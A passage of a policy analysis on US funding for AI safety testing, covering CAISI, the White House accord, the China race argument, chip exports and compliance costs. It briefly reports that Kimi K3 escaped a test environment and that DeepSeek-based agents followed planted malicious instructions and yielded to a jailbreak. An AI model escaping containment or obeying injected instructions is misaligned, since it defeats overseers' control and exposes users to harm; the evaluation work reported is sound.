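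A government laboratory could also have an accident. Khanna cited reports that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment during an outside evaluation in August. If CAISI runs more tests on agents that can hack, it will need to spend part of any new money on containing them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

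It is unclear how much outsiders will see. A supportive opinion piece, Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), says the companies agreed to embed third-party evaluators in their laboratories, and these evaluators could also check whether companies kept future promises. An external auditor might do that, or only review a company's paperwork once a year. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the accord.

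Townhall prefers the accord to years of rulemaking, because agencies move far more slowly than the technology. The delay is a real problem, and a voluntary promise can take effect the next day, but a company can abandon it just as quickly. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them.

OpenAI describes a related problem from the companies' side in *People must remain in control of the future*, which looks back on its September pause. The company says it makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It paused to its own disadvantage, unable to tell whether its rivals were being as careful. OpenAI apparently didn't know of any reliable way to compare companies that the accord had produced by then.

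CAISI could sensibly spend a larger budget on checking the auditors' work or comparing results across companies. But someone would still have to give it access to the auditors' evidence and decide what happens to a company that breaks its commitments. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told the Associated Press it was unclear what role government testing would play if companies also hired their own evaluators.

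In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. CNA describes his task as coordinating government efforts to keep America's lead in AI, and does not mention enforcing the accord. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also has a role in the force. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that with these appointments the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, which overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

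### Influence without regulatory power in Britain

UK AISI can't order a company to change or withdraw a model either. But it appears to have more influence than CAISI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a supporter of AI safety research. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI.

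Those documents may understate CAISI's work, because the companies choose what to include and CAISI was under pressure in June to keep its assessments private. But UK AISI also seems to have more influence within its own government than CAISI does. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its findings inform other regulators' work.

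Neither institute has regulatory power, so that can't explain the difference between them. Money and political standing both could, because UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and better connections. Comparing the institutes can't separate these effects. A bigger budget pays for tests that can find weaknesses others miss, and finding them is a good way to earn a government's respect.

CAISI lost its director in April and had to hold back reports in June, even though its appropriation hadn't fallen. Those were political decisions. More money might have made CAISI harder to ignore, but the administration could have made the same decisions about a larger office.

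UK AISI's influence has limits too. The British government can't easily stop an American company from releasing a model in America, and Transformer doesn't credit the institute with blocking or delaying any release. But it has found problems, gotten companies to acknowledge them, and kept publishing. It was still releasing its own results on leading Chinese models in July, a month after CAISI reportedly received its instruction to stop.

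### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press in the autumn that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there, and the White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Their account is consistent with an earlier report by The Information, carried by CNA, that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. That report also relied on an unnamed official, who attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

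The move could help CAISI. People close to the president made the June decisions, and an office several levels down in the Commerce Department had little chance of changing their minds. Kratsios has told Congress that the centre could use more resources, and he would be well placed to argue for them when the White House edits next year's budget request. The British example supports this, since UK AISI probably gains a good deal from having a senior staff member who advises the prime minister.

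But Cairncross, the other official who would supervise the three, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. An administration that wants American AI to dominate may not welcome a report that a leading American model is unsafe.

Political control can also discredit accurate findings. If CAISI found a serious flaw in Anthropic's next model, many people would suspect that the White House had wanted that result, given the quarrel with the Pentagon and the removal of Burns. They would be just as suspicious of a clean report on a company friendlier to the president. Republicans who feared that the Biden administration would use NIST to control the output of AI models have a similar reason to dislike the arrangement, because a future Democratic president could inherit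 it.

CAISI might well get more money and less independence at the same time. UK AISI is close to the head of government and still publishes, so CAISI's distance from the White House may matter less than the rules governing the relationship. An informal reporting line makes it hard to find out later who asked for a report to be changed. Congress could require that instructions to CAISI be in writing, that it publish regularly, and that its director serve a fixed term. These requirements would cost almost nothing, although the president would probably still choose the director.

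## The argument from competition with China

Rules about how CAISI reports its findings would not slow any company. Rules for the companies themselves might, and members of Congress who oppose them often give competition with China as the reason. The argument goes like this:

1. The country that leads in AI gains military security and economic power.
2. The United States is only a little ahead of China.
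3. Rules slow American developers.
4. China will not slow down to match.
5. American rules should therefore be light.

Most of the argument appears in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Kratsios signed with David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. They describe a race for "global dominance" and claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. They write that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to keep the lead. Time reported that Trump promised at the plan's launch "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence".

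Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'*. In a May interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he asked what would happen if America paused and China didn't. The same month, Cruz said at the start of a Senate Commerce hearing that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with European-style rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI testified that it was hard to say how far ahead America was, but that the lead wasn't a huge amount of time.

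The administration has been inconsistent about the size of America's lead. In September 2025 Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. If he was right, American developers had time for safety tests.

### What it implies for safety funding

The argument's conclusion is about rules rather than funding. A bigger budget for CAISI doesn't slow a developer that submits its models voluntarily, and none of the five steps is a reason for the government to know less about what AI systems can do. Someone who thinks the US lead is small has an extra reason to pay for measuring it.

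The Action Plan treats testing as a way to compete. The White House reasons that, because America leads, the dangers in American models will soon appear in its adversaries' models too. The plan assigns CAISI to compare what American and foreign systems can do and to track how widely people use the foreign ones. It also recommends a Pentagon research programme on how models work inside and how to control them, because the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

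Funding could still hurt the US in its competition with China, because CAISI would hire some of its new technical staff from American AI companies. If it hired 150 people, a few of them might otherwise have made the next model better, but the companies employ thousands of people, so the loss would be small.

### What a lead is worth

The White House's claim is about having the largest ecosystem, not the most capable model. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the May 2025 hearing that the most important factor would be whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely. If he is right, a company could release a model two weeks late and lose very little, provided customers still preferred its products.

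A lead of a few months is more valuable in hacking, because defenders with access to the best American models can look for weaknesses in their own networks before attackers have an equally good model. UK AISI calls this period "preparation time". It is only useful if someone tests the models and warns the defenders.

The lead would matter most if AI systems became good enough to speed up the development of their successors, because a country four months ahead might then pull away for good. A mistake by the leader would also be far more dangerous in that case.

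### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual measure of the gap is how long ago an American company released a model as good as the latest Chinese one. CAISI (2026) put it at about eight months in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months for that model and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, but only on hacking tasks. After the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that the American lead was gone.

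| Chinese model | Who compared it | Field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | NIST, September 2025 | software engineering and hacking | best American model solved over 20% more tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | five fields combined | about 8 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, July 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months behind |
| Kimi K3 | Arena, reported by Axios, July 2026 | building the visible part of websites and apps | ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
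| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | hacking | "significantly below" the leading models |

CAISI estimated the eight-month gap with a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored far higher. CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

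The gap on individual tests varied widely around the average. DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent on a well-known set of science questions, against 96 per cent for GPT-5.5. On a hacking test, the figures were 32 and 71 per cent. Results on the tests DeepSeek chose suggested that its model was only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included private ones that DeepSeek could not have trained on, so CAISI's estimate is probably better.

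The British estimate compares models anyone can download with models their developers keep closed. It roughly compares the two countries only because the best downloadable models in the study were Chinese and the best closed ones American. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on 70 short tasks, but in a simulated attack on a company's network it got only as far as a model nearly seven months old. The institute measured gaps of six to ten months in 2025, so the lead seems to be shrinking, at least in hacking.

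Kimi K3's results are compatible because Arena ranks models largely by which answers people prefer, and a model can write attractive web pages without being good at breaking into computers. On a test of exploiting weaknesses in Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Unlike the American models, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target. The assessment was preliminary, used only a few tests, and did not measure K3's ability in science or mathematics.

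K3 finished the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI and UK AISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. A Chinese model can therefore be dangerous even if it is well behind the best American ones.

The evidence supports the claim that the US lead is small, if small means less than a year. But the lead varies by field, and a new release on either side can change it within weeks. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working on GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 when K3 appeared.

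### How much of the lead a test would cost

Suppose that America is four months ahead of China and a law requires two weeks of testing before each release. A developer that stopped all work during a test would lose about 12 per cent of that lead. If the lead were eight months, it would lose about 6 per cent.

A company that released four major models a year and stopped for two weeks each time would lose eight weeks a year, nearly half of a four-month lead. At that rate, China would be ahead within a few years, other things being equal.

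Developers have no reason to stop work while testers examine a finished model. The company's researchers can train the next one in the meantime, so testing hardly slows technical progress. The company would start earning money from the finished model two weeks later, and its staff would spend some time answering questions. It could avoid the delay by giving the testers a nearly final version while it prepared for the launch.

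The competition argument is much stronger against a long or unpredictable licensing process than against a short test with a deadline. A regulator that took six months to approve each model would delay releases by more than the entire US lead, and companies might train fewer models if they couldn't tell whether they would be allowed to sell them.

The lack of a settled process can also cause delays. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 18 days in June 2026 after the Commerce Department improvised a response to one jailbreak. The outage lasted longer than the test in the example, and it happened under an administration that favours light regulation.

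The rules that slow American AI companies most may have little to do with model safety. In the Action Plan, the White House complains that environmental permits and other regulations make it "almost impossible" to build data centres and power plants fast enough. American electricity capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, it points out, while China has rapidly built out its grid. If a data centre waits an extra year for power, the delay is three times as long as a four-month lead. Congress could speed up the permits and still require tests. (Delay is only part of the burden of regulation, since companies also have to pay for compliance.)

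### China's own rules

Chinese developers work under binding AI rules too. Since 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. It added rules on synthetic media in January 2023 and on generative AI that August. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company usually has to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

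China already checks AI models before the public can use them, a step that many American opponents of regulation say would lose the United States the race. Chinese companies have narrowed the gap anyway. They might have moved even faster without the checks, but their progress is hard to reconcile with the idea that any review before release is ruinous.

The Chinese rules are mostly about political control, though. They largely exempt research and products that aren't offered to the public in mainland China, and the standard test questions concentrate on forbidden content rather than on whether a model can plan a cyberattack. When British and American testers asked K3 to attempt a cyberattack, its safeguards did not stop it. An American developer could fairly say that its Chinese rivals face no serious safety test, and there is little sign that Beijing would introduce one just because Washington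 did.

Competition with China is a good reason to avoid rules that would long delay American AI development. It matters much less for a rule that would cause almost no delay, because America could adopt it alone without giving China much of an advantage.

### Chips and computing power

Many people who follow the competition think that access to advanced chips matters more than regulation. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American restrictions on chips and had never been money. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that export controls would largely decide whether China could match the United States in the next few years. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips, and China can't yet make enough good ones. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in June 2025 that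 Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year.

If this view is right, Congress can protect the US lead far better by enforcing export controls than by exempting developers from a test. The White House's Action Plan makes much the same case for controls, calling the denial of computing power to adversaries a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". The plan proposes checking where chips are after they are sold and closing gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment.

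Kessler's agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is part of the Commerce Department, like NIST. Congress raised the bureau's budget from about $191 million in FY2025 to about $235 million for FY2026, more than 20 times CAISI's ceiling. The money has to cover export licences and investigations for all kinds of goods, from aircraft parts to chemicals, so it isn't a lot for tracking smuggled chips worldwide. Still, Congress evidently funds keeping technology from China more readily than testing it.

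Controls on chips have limits. Axios reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through large smuggling networks. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and other Chinese developers of using millions of exchanges with American models for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Neither method depends on how strictly Congress regulates American developers.

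### Selling chips to China

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful but no longer top-of-the-range AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, more than four times Kessler's highest estimate of how many chips Huawei could make in 2025. The approved sales included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies.

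Lau and colleagues add that the sellers had not shipped any of these chips by then, and that Nvidia says it has stopped supplying the H200 to China. The approvals still show the risk the administration was willing to take.

Officials defend the sales as a way to compete. In July 2025, when the government was reopening sales of a weaker chip, Lutnick said America should sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology. Sacks argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the profits to improve its chips and then sell them elsewhere. When Trump announced the H200 decision, he said Nvidia's newest chips would stay off limits and the government would take a quarter of the revenue.

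This could work if Chinese companies stayed dependent on American chips. But the Chinese government wants them to buy from Chinese suppliers, and in 2025 it told some to avoid certain Nvidia chips. If the companies used American chips to train better models now and switched to Huawei's once those were good enough, America would have given up some of its lead for a few years of sales.

The chip sales also seem inconsistent with the case against safety rules. If a four-month lead matters so much that developers can't spend two weeks on a test, it is hard to see why the government should offer their rivals hundreds of thousands of chips. This doesn't refute the competition argument, which can be sound even if its supporters don't act on it. Members of Congress who want both light rules and tight chip controls are consistent.

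According to Lau and colleagues, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill in November 2026. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. Also in November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule addressing a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres.

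### Testing and standards as an export advantage

Some supporters of CAISI also appeal to competition, arguing that testing will help American companies sell more. A foreign bank that can't judge an AI model for itself may prefer one that a trusted laboratory has examined. The Action Plan attributes slow adoption of AI in industries such as health care partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. CAISI's tasks also include ensuring "U.S. dominance of international AI standards", according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

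CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation produced results that American companies could use to market their models. Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. When testers used a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly harmful requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

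It is much less clear that findings like these change what people buy. NIST found weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, but it also reported that downloads of them had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent between January 2025 and the evaluation. Kimi K3 costs 40 per cent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and customers can run it on their own machines. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A cautious bank may pay extra for a tested model, but a start-up with little money may not.

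The government can also lose the advantage by boasting. A customer in Brazil has little reason to trust an office whose political leaders announce that "American AI dominates". CAISI's technical work has been more even-handed. In 2025 it found that a comparable American model was cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven tests. Foreign buyers are more likely to believe a tester that publishes results unfavorable to its own country, or one that works with an ally, as CAISI did on K3.

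### Why a close race can be dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used a simple mathematical model to study how rivalry affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has its own capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

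A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning safely is worth 1 to the winner. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its chance of a good result falls to the same level. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1, because if it chose a higher one, the runner-up would cut its own safety and overtake it. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ/*e*, or zero if Δ is at least *e*.

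With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in general the leader takes less care when the race is closer. More teams can also raise the risk. Surprisingly, better information about who is ahead can raise it too, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to take risks.

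Supporters of light regulation can reply that a safe leader must first stay in the lead, and the model partly supports this. Suppose that in the close race, where the lead is 0.1, the government requires only the leader to choose a safety level of at least 0.3. The runner-up can then win with a level just under 0.2. If it does, the less scrupulous team wins and the risk of disaster is still about 80 per cent.

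Under a stricter rule that made the leader choose 0.9, the runner-up could win with just under 0.8, and the risk would fall to about 20 per cent. The leader would lose the race but could expect a result worth about 0.4, twice what it could expect without any rule. If the leader thought a rival's victory was as bad as a disaster, though, that result would be worth nothing to it. Much of the disagreement about China is over how bad a Chinese victory would be. A senator who would regard one as a catastrophe can reasonably accept more risk of an accident than one who would merely dislike it.

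Safety research can help without any rule. If new methods halved how much a given amount of care slows development, the leader in the close race could raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. This is a better argument for public funding than most arguments about exports, because it holds even if China uses the same research and never agrees to anything.

The model leaves out several features of real competition. It has one race and one winner, while real companies overtake each other repeatedly and sell products along the way. It assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their systems are, whereas CAISI exists mostly to find that out. Its teams also can't copy a competitor, which Moonshot allegedly did.

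OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other at least as closely as they compete with the Chinese company Moonshot, and a federal rule that binds both doesn't put either behind the other. Such a rule could relieve some of the pressure OpenAI described after its September pause, even if China did nothing.

### Talks with China

In the racing model, less enmity between rivals makes everyone safer, which is one reason for them to talk. In September 2026 Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese write "AI".

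The channel had no start date, and the two sides hadn't said which incidents would count or what information they would share, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would go further and that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump, by contrast, had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

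None of this obliges China to slow down. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He said America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

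The talks weaken the assumption that China will ignore whatever America does about safety. The two countries had already agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A government can try to win the AI race and still want to be told if its rival's AI agents accidentally break into a hospital's computers.

Someone in Washington has to know about the accident before such a call can happen. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would also need technical staff to run the channel, perhaps at their existing AI safety institutions. CAISI would be an obvious place for the American staff, but Congress has not yet given it the money or required the reports.

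## The argument from regulatory burden and the fight over state laws

If Congress required AI companies to report serious incidents, each company would need someone to write the reports and probably a lawyer to check them. Opponents of regulation say that such duties add up, so that engineers spend their time on paperwork, small companies can't keep up, and the largest companies end up with fewer rivals. This argument would matter even if America had no foreign competitors.

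### How a rule can slow research

Many compliance costs are fixed. A company with 20 employees needs about as long to write a safety plan as one with 2,000. The smaller company rarely has a compliance department, so it has to pay outside lawyers or take engineers off other work. In 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a bill on "high-risk" AI systems partly for this reason, according to *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups. Engine quotes him as saying the bill would be "especially onerous" for small firms.

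Delays can also hurt a start-up: if it has enough cash for a year and spends three months waiting for a permit, it loses a quarter of the time it has to find customers.

Companies also lose money when they can't tell what the law will be. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mostly on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A company that had spent two years preparing for the first law would have wasted some of that work. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that this kind of uncertainty holds back innovation more than regulation does.

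State laws can also place conflicting demands on a company. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect or keep to do so (reported in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Large companies can gain from regulatory burdens. If a rule costs an established company $1 million but keeps out a rival that would have taken $10 million of its profits, the company is better off.

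### What compliance costs

The closest thing to an official estimate of compliance costs for frontier developers comes from a rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which never took effect. It would have had developers of the most advanced models report to the department every quarter. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an American Enterprise Institute analysis, the department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the rate that economists working for California used for lawyers, reporting would have cost each company about $33,500 a year.

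Industry groups told the department that this was much too low. Peko Wan, a chief executive quoted in the trade press, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Her company helps shops accept cryptocurrency and doesn't develop frontier models, so this is an outsider's guess. Official estimates are also unreliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

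Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers. For the federal rule, Claude estimated that compliance would take 1,140 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. For other rules, the chatbots' estimates were mostly higher than the official figures, and he takes this as a sign that officials underestimate costs. He seems to give the estimates too much weight, since the chatbots had no records from companies that had complied.

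A rule's total cost depends heavily on how many companies it covers. California's economists studied two privacy rules and estimated that a risk assessment would cost each business $6,768 in the first year, and that changes to automated decision-making would cost another $21,874 to $32,810. Later years would cost 15 to 30 per cent as much. Up to 52,326 businesses might have to comply, so the first-year total came to about $1 billion. By comparison, if 15 frontier developers each paid Wan's highest figure, the total would be about $12 million.

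Estimates of the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act vary even more. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a paper on using language models to check compliance, cites estimates of two and a half days and €7,500 to assess one system, and of up to 17 per cent of an AI project's total cost. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Part of the difference is that the €7,500 covers only the assessment, while the €400,000 covers compliance in general. The European Commission's estimate of two and a half days and the 17 per cent estimate both date from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the law.

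These figures are weak evidence about the burden of frontier safety duties. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover products such as software that screens job applicants. TechRound's *Experts Comment* points out that a three-person start-up making such a product has the same duties as a company with 10,000 people. The Act has separate duties for models with "systemic risk". The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face those duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

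Frontier developers had also done some of the work before any law required it. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on how they would manage severe risks from their models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A law requiring such a policy costs these companies less than it costs a company that has to write one from scratch. They still have to pay lawyers to check every sentence, because breaking a promise in the policy can then lead to a fine.

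### Investment after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that technology rules can reduce investment comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. The economist Jian Jia and colleagues studied nearly 100,000 investment deals in the EU and the United States and found that American investors' venture investment in the EU fell by 13 per cent, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025). Comparing the two markets helps separate the law's effect from booms and slumps that hit both.

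In another commentary, ITIF (2025) says that all venture investment in European technology firms has fallen by 26 per cent relative to the United States since the law was enacted. The two figures are compatible because they cover different investors. ITIF also gives a cumulative investment gap of $1.21 trillion between 2015 and 2024, but the privacy law can't explain most of that, because the period begins three years before the law took effect and Europe was already well behind. Over the past decade, annual venture investment averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 per cent in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, a summary of Jia's study.

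Brookings warns that rules rarely change in isolation, which makes their effects hard to measure, though it accepts some evidence that the GDPR costs small firms more. For a member of Congress, the bigger problem is that the GDPR covers almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, including a start-up on its first day. An investor in a small European software firm had good reason to worry about the GDPR, but would have little reason to worry about a law that binds a handful of companies with thousands of employees.

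More recent evidence on AI rules is weaker. In a February 2026 survey by ACT, a trade group for app makers, 58 per cent of EU and UK developers said regulation had delayed a launch, according to TechRound. Their reported losses from legal uncertainty averaged between €94,000 and €322,000 per firm a year. Companies with a complaint may have been more likely to answer. But if the figures are roughly right, the losses would be serious for a small firm and support the case against broad rules that keep changing.

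### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, and all three are much narrower than the GDPR. California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Counting affiliates stops a big company from avoiding these duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

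A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a report on what the model can do, how people should use it and what the risk assessments found. It has 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Employees get a confidential way to raise concerns. According to Brookings, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

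New York enacted its RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. It also requires a published safety plan but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). The amended act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The Illinois law has similar transparency requirements and, from 2028, also requires outside experts to audit developers, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. In California and New York, developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

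None of these laws requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a model. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Its penalties could have reached 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that took $200 million of computing, the first penalty could have been as high as $20 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

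CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, finds that the states' stricter proposals have generally failed, while those closer to what companies already do have become law. This is reassuring for someone worried about regulatory burden, but someone worried about catastrophe may be less pleased that the laws mostly require companies to write and publish their own plans.

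### A start-up and a large developer

Suppose a 20-person start-up spends $5 million a year, or $250,000 per person, and a large developer spends all of its $500 million in revenue. If both had to follow a reporting rule like the one that the Commerce Department proposed, they would pay the following shares of their budgets:

| Estimated cost per company | Start-up, $5 million budget | Developer, $500 million budget |
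|---|---|---|
| $33,500 (official hours at the lawyers' rate) | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| $570,000 (Wan's low figure) | 11.4% | 0.11% |
| $815,500 (Wan's high figure) | 16.3% | 0.16% |
| $815,500, with small companies exempt | 0% | 0.16% |

At Wan's high figure, the start-up would spend as much on compliance as on three of its 20 employees, while the cost to the large developer would be negligible. Even at the official estimate, the start-up would spend a hundred times as large a share of its budget on compliance as the large developer would. Opponents of regulation are therefore right that imposing the same duty on every company would favour large ones.

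If companies below the revenue threshold are exempt, the start-up pays nothing. The large developer pays the same as before, so it is at a slight disadvantage. Compliance would have to cost about six times Wan's highest figure to reach 1 per cent of the developer's budget. Even at that price, few companies would turn down customers just to keep their revenue under $500 million.

The start-up would be very unlikely to reach the computing threshold anyway. Training GPT-4 cost about $41 million, according to the research group Epoch AI's figures, cited in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). GPT-4 is thought to have used about a fifth of 10^26 operations, so a model that crossed California's threshold would have cost about $200 million at the same price per operation. Newer chips have made computing cheaper, but probably not cheap enough for a company with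 $5 million.

Regulation can still affect exempt companies. Engine argues that rules for the most resource-heavy models also affect start-ups that build products on them. A developer might raise its prices or withdraw a model, as Anthropic did when it withdrew one for 18 days in June 2026. But a large developer that passed on all of an $815,500 cost to its customers would raise its prices by less than 0.2 per cent.

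### Whether the thresholds will hold

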